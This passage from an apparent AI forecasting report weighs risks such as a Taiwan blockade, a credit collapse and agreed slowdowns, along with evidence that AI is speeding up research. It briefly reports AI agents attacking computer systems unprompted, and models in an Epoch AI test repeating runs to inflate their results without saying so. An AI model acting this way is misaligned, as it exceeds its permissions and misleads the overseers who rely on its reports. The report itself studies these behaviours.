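Researchers would go on improving their methods with the chips they had. Jones's law of research, introduced earlier, gives a rough idea of how far they would get. If the research input stays constant, and efficiency A starts at 1 and is growing at rate g when the stop begins, the law has the solution

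A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where t is the time in years and β again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose efficiency had been rising threefold a year, so that g is ln 3, or about 1.1. With β at 0.5, efficiency after two years is (1 + 0.5 × 1.1 × 2)², or 4.4 times its starting level, compared with 9 times on the old trend. METR's range for β, from 1 down to 0.3, gives 3.2 to 5.4 times. On these assumptions, about half to three-quarters of algorithmic progress, measured in doublings, would survive a two-year stop.

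The true figure could be lower. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, researchers would find fewer of these gains without more chips. The figure could also be higher, because the calculation holds the research input constant, while AI systems that do research become more productive as their software improves. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute suggests that a chip shortage would slow progress less now than it would have in 2024.

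If each doubling of effective compute adds an estimated 0.45 doublings of the time horizon, the horizon would double about once in the two years instead of 2.6 times. If a blockade begins in January 2028 and slows progress from July, the delay in reaching a one-month horizon depends on how fast AI was progressing before then. At the central pace of a doubling every six months, AI has by July completed three of the four doublings required, and the last one takes about 16 months instead of six. This moves the milestone from January to November 2029, still well inside the range. At the slow pace of a doubling a year, it moves from January 2031 to April 2032. At the fast pace, AI has already reached a one-month horizon before the shortage has any effect.

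### How likely a Taiwan shock is

*Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review of forecasts and scenarios from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, describes some form of blockade as the most likely way for China to use force. The scenario writers doubted that China could yet both occupy the island and defeat an American intervention. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and 70% before 2035, but only a 13% chance of China controlling at least half of Taiwan before 2030. The blockade figures imply a hazard rate of about 11% a year to 2030 and 13% a year from then to 2035, a very high rate for an event that most AI forecasts leave out.

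Estimates for the near term are lower. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely. Anti-corruption campaigns have disrupted the Chinese military, and China's leaders hope for a favourable result in Taiwan's 2028 election. They may consider force if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins again. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, calls talk of a 2027 deadline a mirage. In late July 2026, traders gave an invasion by the end of 2027 a 13% chance, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, but they had traded only about $16,000 in the previous day.

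All of this is consistent with the risk rising after the election, in the years when the running example's milestone is due, so a forecaster should not spread the risk evenly over the decade.

A blockade of Taiwan might not halt chip production. China might inspect ships for a few weeks and let cargo planes leave, and chips are light enough to go by air. But the factories would need electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. If one blockade in three stopped production for a year or more (a guess), the Metaculus figures would imply a 13% chance of such a stop before 2030 and 23% before 2035. Such a stop is still a wild card in a forecast to 2030, but a forecast to 2035 should include it as an ordinary uncertainty, with its own probability and a range of delays.

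The 2028 election result is the clearest warning sign because its timing is roughly known. Other signs are China filling the gaps in its military command, and unusual stockpiling of fuel by Taiwan or of chips by American buyers. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that cooperation over chips deepens American interest in Taiwan's security, which could deter an attack. Each new chip factory in Arizona reduces the damage an attack would do, but might also weaken that interest.

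### A financing collapse

The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Major indices fell less, by 4% to 6% over three months, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

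A stock market fall slows AI progress only indirectly, because it doesn't reduce the cash companies already hold. Companies raise less from each new share they sell, lenders become more cautious, and shareholders press managers to spend less. Young AI companies that rely on selling shares are affected first. Large cloud companies can keep spending for longer from their own earnings, but they have also begun to borrow heavily.

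The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warns that stress is now more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to others, though it had found little spillover from the autumn's falls. It also reports that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, which makes borrowing more expensive. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the big cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. This is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to World Journal's Chinese-language account of the Bank's report, *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The companies owe or have promised more than $4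 trillion, including off-balance-sheet commitments such as leases and guarantees.

The four largest companies planned to spend about $745 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026. The $305 billion in borrowing equals about 40% of that, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same companies. If the companies could no longer borrow and had to cut spending by the full $305 billion, it would fall to about $440 billion, roughly the 2025 level. Even a severe credit crisis would therefore leave a great deal of money for chips.

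Suppose spending on AI chips falls by 40% and stays there for two years, while chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year. If capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the previous year's purchases make up 60% of the installed stock. The first year of the slump then adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.3, or 47% of that stock, and the second adds 1.3 times that amount, or 61%, so capacity still doubles over the two years. The table compares this slump with the stop in Taiwan's production. Both cases set β to 0.5 and λ, the exponent on research input, to 0.6, which reproduces the threefold annual trend in efficiency.

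| After two years | Installed capacity | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Doublings of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 6.3× | 9× | 56× | 2.6 |
| Chip spending falls 40% | 2.1× | 5.7× | 12× | 1.6 |
| No new chips | 1× | 4.4× | 4.4× | 1.0 |

The slump lowers the horizon by one doubling, compared with 1.6 for the complete stop. The effect would also take a year or two to appear, because companies have already signed leases and begun construction. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes this lag in a scenario written for CFG. Funding for large data centers becomes scarce, but in mid-2026 developers still train models with well over 10^27 operations, on sites that companies had funded before the downturn. Capability levels off only in late 2026. Progress actually accelerated in 2026, but the scenario's order of events is believable.

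### What past AI winters suggest

Funding for AI has collapsed twice before, in periods that researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its supporters promised, and support for the field then shrank at most British universities. The US Defense Department's research agency cut its AI grants around the same time. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and specialized computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. American defence funding for AI fell again soon after.

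The field of AI has had two collapses in the 70 years since its founding conference in 1956, which gives a base rate of about 3% a year, or 13% over five years. Because there were only two events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.3% to 10% a year.

Even that wide interval may not apply to the late 2020s. A few officials could end the earlier booms by withdrawing grants, but AI companies now have more than a billion users and many paying customers. The earlier winters also followed disappointing results, whereas a collapse in 2027 could come while AI was still improving quickly, because revenue had grown more slowly than debt.

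A modern collapse could be worse in another respect. Computers became cheaper and faster through both winters because banks, engineers and households kept buying them, and AI researchers benefited when funding returned. AI is now the main source of demand for the most advanced chips. If developers stop buying, chip makers have less money and less reason to design the next generation, so the 30% annual gain in cost-effectiveness could shrink too.

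The dotcom crash of 2000 is a closer parallel in some ways. TVN24's *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"* reports that in December 2025 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, pointed out that today's AI companies, unlike those of the dotcom bubble, have positive cash flow. That was a good point at the time, but it is weaker now that capital spending is overtaking that cash flow.

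A modest slowdown in investment is an ordinary uncertainty that belongs in the main forecast as a wider range for spending growth. Anyone who assumes that budgets will keep rising 70% a year already has a reason to lower the bottom of that range. A 40% cut lasting two years is still a wild card, but it is much more likely than it was before AI companies began to borrow on this scale. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that a sharp correction in share prices could reduce British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points. Such a recession would also hurt AI companies' customers, which would deepen the cut.

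Cancelled orders, failed bond sales and lower spending plans for 2027 would all be warning signs. Rising revenue is less reassuring than it looks. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. If a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products, the chip maker's sales rise without any new customer paying for AI.

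### Delaying a release and slowing development

Governments and developers can hold back AI by keeping a finished model from the public or by slowing work on its successors, and the two affect forecasts very differently.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For those 19 days, the best publicly available system was worse than it had been before the order. The order did not stop anyone from training new models, so it should hardly change forecasts of the best system in existence.

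If developers in the running example hold every new model for six months before release, the public gets a system with a one-month horizon in July 2029 instead of January 2029, but the horizon doubles as quickly as before. If a rule halves the pace of development, the date moves to January 2031. Long release delays can also slow development somewhat, because a company earns nothing from a model while it can't sell it.

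Forecasters need to specify whether their predictions cover public or internal systems. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities. If they did this while research continued, public benchmarks would show a slowdown that was not happening inside the laboratories.

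### An agreed slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gives two reasons: AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress much faster since the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Developers would keep training models but take more time to make them safe. Amodei argues that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

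A delay of one to two years would move the example's central date from January 2029 to between January 2030 and January 2031. That date would stay just inside the range, but the slow case would fall well outside it. The delay is measured against a pace that Amodei considers far above the earlier trend. If AI-assisted research has doubled the speed of progress and an agreement halves it, progress returns to the earlier trend, and a forecast based on that trend needs no correction.

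The proposal had unusually broad support within the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed it, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed a petition for a deliberate pace, according to Khaleej Times' *'Risks are serious': Anthropic CEO calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The governments that would have to enforce a limit were less supportive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

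On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits don't limit development, but they could make a later limit easier to enforce.

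In November, Amodei (2026) called for a law with speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also rejected a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and so encourages its rivals to race as well. The objection is fair. A chief executive's support for a slowdown gives forecasters little reason to lower their estimates until the company gives up some speed that its rivals keep.

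### A court order or a halt after an incident

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, the Claims Journal reported. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Because the suit targets development rather than release, a win would have a far larger effect than the June withdrawal. That seems unlikely to happen soon, since a judge would have to stop much of an industry under laws written for ordinary business disputes, and the companies would appeal. An order would not bind Chinese developers, so the world's best system might keep improving, though from a lower level.

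A serious accident could change the politics much faster than a lawsuit. The attacks by OpenAI's agents did little economic damage and led to essays, evaluators and an accord, but no halt. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A simulation should therefore raise the hazard rate of a halt as the simulated AI becomes more capable.

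Past halts in other fields give some idea of how long one in AI might last. In July 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference in February 1975 agreed on conditions for resuming most of them. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 Max worldwide in March 2019, after two crashes, and the United States cleared it to fly again 20 months later. Airlines could not fly the aircraft during the grounding, but Boeing kept building it until January 2020. A 20-month halt in AI development would move the example's central date to September 2030, again inside the range.

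These cases suggest that a halt would be short, but in both, experts could say what would make it safe to resume. Biologists could specify laboratory containment, and Boeing could correct the software that had caused the crashes. If nobody knew why an AI system had caused a disaster, or how to prevent the next one, a halt could last much longer.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that regulation would derail their milestone by 2043, or less than 2% a year. They wrote in 2023, before the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed a slowdown, so the annual chance of some form of restraint is probably higher now. Release delays have already happened, and any forecast of public systems should account for them. Limits on development are a critical uncertainty, and a forecaster can give one range with them and another without. A complete halt in the leading countries remains a wild card.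 The most informative signs would be a limit on the pace of development in a bill that Congress seems likely to pass, talks between the United States and China about inspecting each other's data centers, and a developer leaving its own chips idle.

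## Events that could push AI progress above the forecast range

In the running example, AI progress is above the range if a system reaches a one-month time horizon before May 2028. This could result from a much better training method, a sudden increase in computing power, or AI speeding up AI research, which it has already begun to do.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be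 surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold increase in the growth of benchmark scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other laboratories' models gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure matters for forecasts of the world's best system, because a company that starts slowly and then catches up will seem to accelerate even if the frontier advances steadily. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and warns that the benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the benchmarks have sometimes understated practical gains.

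METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions, arguing that the details could show rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave forecasters relying on the judgement of one team. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the team's members disagreed among themselves.

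### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version.

If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to contribute half of all progress, and compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in efficiency research, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour needed to maintain the pace keeps rising. Cotra puts it at about ten times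 by now, and Anthropic's employees estimated 12.

Without that last correction, the same arithmetic converts any productivity estimate into a pace of progress. If researchers are 12 times as productive, progress is 2.2 times as fast. If they overestimate their productivity by a factor of two, progress is still 1.7 times as fast.

Earlier estimates of the productivity gain were lower. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated from the amount of code Anthropic merged per day, which was eight times the 2021–2024 level, that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output. A doubling of productivity makes progress only 1.2 times as fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted a survey result in which Anthropic's staff put the gain from the model Mythos Preview at about fourfold, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much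 AI helps them. Todd thought AI's help was probably too small to explain that model's jump in scores, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at first.

### The forecasts that followed

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts, mainly because of METR's study. They estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

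All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several methods support the new dates.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
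| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gain per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from one company. The February date deserves the least weight. The project got it by keeping its old model and discarding the simulated runs that didn't match METR's estimate. This is a sound way to update a model that is roughly right, but fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's runs had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up, so the surviving runs have unusual parameter values. The project has not worked out why the model was wrong. Requiring the runs to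 match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 as well makes the date later.

METR's figure may also be too high, and filtering on it ignores that possibility. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Suppose a forecaster had expected 1.2, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7, and takes METR's evidence to give an 80% interval of 1.2 to 2.4. If both estimates follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, combining them gives about 1.4. Forecasters with little basis for their earlier estimate should end up closer to 1.7.

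In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the shift towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Allowing for a possible slowdown lowers the overall chance further. For example, if the chance is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays the milestone past 2027, the overall chance is 45%.

### What AI can do without researchers

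The best evidence against these dates comes from tests in which AI does a whole research project by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

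On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. The figure fell to 15% after correcting for the slowdown and counting only the legitimate part of the gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated near-identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and their write-ups did not make this clear. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still could not fully match it, so they had trouble both having ideas and carrying them out.

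*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar findings from two case studies. Agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results.

These failures are compatible with METR's findings, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly helping researchers, not making discoveries by itself. Suppose a researcher spends 11 days of a 12-day project coding, running experiments and analysing data, and one day deciding what to try and whether to believe the result. If AI does the 11 days of work almost instantly, the researcher finishes in about one day and is about 12 times as productive. The same AI would fail to complete the project alone, because it cannot yet do the remaining day's work. Epoch AI's test was also small, since it covered the rediscovery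 of only one invention, and it used public models, while Anthropic's researchers had stronger internal ones.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation much later, but could accept all of METR's measurements. In the 12-day example, if people always have to do the last day's work, productivity can never exceed 12 times its original level, however good AI becomes at the rest.

All the measurements can therefore be right, and the disagreement about dates is over how soon AI will learn to do the remaining work. METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more without human help, and found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. These findings favour the earlier dates, although METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

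### A single algorithmic breakthrough

The transformer is the obvious precedent for a breakthrough in training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that it reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, that is 11% to 38% of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain they found between 2012 and 2023. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a larger share.

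If each doubling of effective compute adds 0.45 doublings of the time horizon, a 3- to 46-fold gain equals 4 to 15 months of progress at the running example's central pace. A laboratory that found a method in 2027 with a gain of at least eightfold could therefore reach the milestone before May 2028.

The efficiency gain from the transformer grows with the size of the training run, so it arrived gradually. Another breakthrough of this kind might likewise look more like a steeper trend than a sudden jump. Forecasters also risk counting such a breakthrough twice, because the threefold annual improvement in efficiency already includes the transformer. Anyone who extends that trend is assuming that researchers will keep making discoveries of similar value. Only a breakthrough that is larger or earlier than the trend implies would push progress above the range.

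Models that reason at length before answering are a more recent example. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence that three of them had accelerated. The best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models, but several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well.

AI progress can rise above the forecast range if the trend speeds up, even without a sudden jump in capability. In the running example, AI has completed one of the four doublings it needs to reach a one-month horizon by July 2027. If a new method then makes progress twice as fast, the remaining three doublings take nine months instead of 18, and AI reaches a one-month horizon in April 2028.

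Forecasters can estimate how often technology jumps from a 2020 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten events clearly worth more than a century of progress on some measure, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in the 1980s that worked at unusually high temperatures. Smaller jumps were more common. The group looked for trends where people suspected a jump, so the survey probably overstates how common jumps are in technology as a whole.

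The counting rule makes the survey less reassuring for AI than it seems. When the time horizon doubles every six months, even ten years of progress means 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase. The 2.5-fold jump that would break the running example's range equals only eight months of progress, far too little to count as a large discontinuity. Jumps of that size could be fairly common even if jumps equal to a century of progress are very rare.

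### A sudden hardware gain

Forecasters would get more warning of a much better chip than of a better algorithm. After building a working prototype, the designer would still have to finish the chip, a manufacturer would have to work out how to produce it, and developers would have to install it in large numbers. These steps usually take at least two years in total, so a chip that could change the forecast for 2028 should already be visible in late 2026.

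A government could increase one developer's computing power faster by giving it other companies' chips. If a developer with a tenth of the world's AI computing power received all the chips held by the five largest holders, it would have almost five times as much computing power within months. Using that for a larger training run would add about one doubling of the time horizon, or six months of progress at the central pace, which is not quite enough to exceed the forecast range.

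### Research acceleration as a driver

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) said AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". By November 2026, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Because research acceleration may already have happened, forecasters should now model it as a driver of progress rather than a wild card.

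Forecasters can partly project the automation of AI research from trends. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would show how quickly automation is advancing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extends the trend in programmers' productivity gains. It subtracts 1 from the productivity multiple, since a multiple of 1 means that AI gives no help, and estimates how quickly the rest doubles.

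This driver is much less predetermined than chip supply, because no construction schedule or contract fixes it, and most of the relevant data are less than two years old. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, warns in its full title that the driver is also becoming harder to observe.

The table applies METR's estimates to the running example, assuming that the forecaster took the doubling times of 4, 6 and 12 months from data before October 2025 and that the time horizon accelerates as much as Anthropic's progress did.

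| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Fast case | Central case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | May 2028 | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| 1.3 times | January 2028 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2 times | September 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| 3 times | June 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

If a forecaster treats 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval for the pace, independent of the original doubling time, the median moves from April 2029 to March 2028, and the new 80% range is August 2027 to May 2029. Doubling times estimated from 2026 data already include some of the acceleration, so applying this adjustment to them would count that part twice.

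The adjustment assumes that the pace stays constant after it rises. This assumption has little effect on when AI reaches a one-month horizon, because that milestone is so close. If the horizon doubles every three months from January 2027, AI reaches it in January 2028. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches it in November 2027. But the assumption determines the upper limit on capability in January 2030. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon is about 41,000 hours by then, or 21 years of one person's work. If the doubling time shrinks as above, the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029, so the forecast has no upper limit.

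A forecaster can still publish an upper limit for 2030 that assumes the pace of AI progress rises no further, and give a separate probability of a further rise. A jump to superintelligence within a month would remain a wild card. One early sign would be AI that matches the human method in a test like Epoch AI's without having seen that method.

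## How published ranges have compared with results

By late 2026, many AI forecasts from 2024 and 2025 could be checked against results. Most had been too low, some by years, although forecasts of test scores one year ahead were fairly accurate. There is also a serious argument that the usual measures exaggerate how quickly AI is improving at real work.

### How to score a range

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten unrelated questions, about eight should contain the result. The chance that five or fewer do is about 3%, so a forecaster who misses five is probably giving ranges that are too narrow.

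Questions about AI are usually related. A model that reasons better will score higher in mathematics and programming, have a longer time horizon and bring in more revenue, so one surprise can push all four results out of their ranges. If every pair of ten questions has a correlation of 0.5, the ten provide about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent questions. A forecaster who misses all ten may have made a single mistake about the pace of progress.

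Counting hits also rewards vagueness, since a range from zero to infinity always contains the result. The interval score corrects for this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the result falls outside the range. A range of 5 to 9 hours scores 4 if the result is 8 hours, and 4 + 10 × 3 = 34 if it is 12. A range of 2 to 20 hours scores 18 in both cases. When a quantity grows exponentially, it is fairer to measure both the width and the size of a miss in doublings.

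### The OECD curves after eight months

The OECD curves start from GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. By April 2026 the horizon had reached three hours, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The accelerating curve doubles 1.15 times in those eight months, reaching only 58 minutes. It does not reach three hours until January 2027.

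The exact date and figure are a little uncertain. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the leading model that spring, to its chart on 8 May, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours instead of three. The table dates each measurement by the month METR published it.

| Model | Published | OECD's three growing curves | Measured 80% horizon |
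|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 38 to 40 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 47 to 48 minutes | About 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 62 to 64 minutes | 3 to 4 hours |

The December figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Anyone who checked the curves against Claude Opus 4.5 would have concluded that the OECD was too optimistic, but the same check five months later led to the opposite conclusion.

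METR also changed its task set between the first and last measurements. In January 2026 it increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new results were within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). GPT-5's 50% horizon had been 2 hours 17 minutes, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 3 hours. If its 80% horizon rose in the same proportion, the curves should start from 34 minutes, and the accelerating one gives 76 minutes for April, still less than half the measured figure. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March, but this lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 20%, so it cannot explain why the result was so high (METR, 2026).

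Measurement noise is a bigger worry. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% horizon is probably less affected, since a horizon of three or four hours is well within the range of the tasks.

The comparison does not show which of the OECD's scenarios is closest to the truth, because the first doubling takes seven months in all of them and the three growing curves are less than two minutes apart after eight months. That shared seven-month assumption was too slow. The horizon had to double about every three months to get from 26 minutes to three hours by April. Even the running example's range of 4 to 12 months per doubling would have been too slow, since it gives an 80% interval of 41 to 104 minutes for April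 2026.

### Todd and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest continuing source of such forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as monthly surveys meant to map what experts and the public believe about AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

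Many of the panel's questions run to the end of 2026, 2030 or 2040, so its published results are still mostly forecasts. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and compared some of its forecasts with events in October 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
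|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

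Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist missed by even more. Todd judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within the stated intervals, or on course to be. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is no evidence of overconfidence. The size of the two misses is stronger evidence. Scores on FrontierMath passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026 a year early, and have almost reached the 97% that Todd expected in 2030. But the questions are related, one participant chose which to write about, and some had not closed. Todd's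 revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so equal overall scores could hide a difference on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, results on the tournament's 2030 questions will show whether the people who did well over three years also do well over eight.

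LEAP can also show whether its members keep revising their answers in one direction, as Metaculus users did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later wave in which the panel answered a first-wave question again.

### The pace of the *AI 2027* scenario

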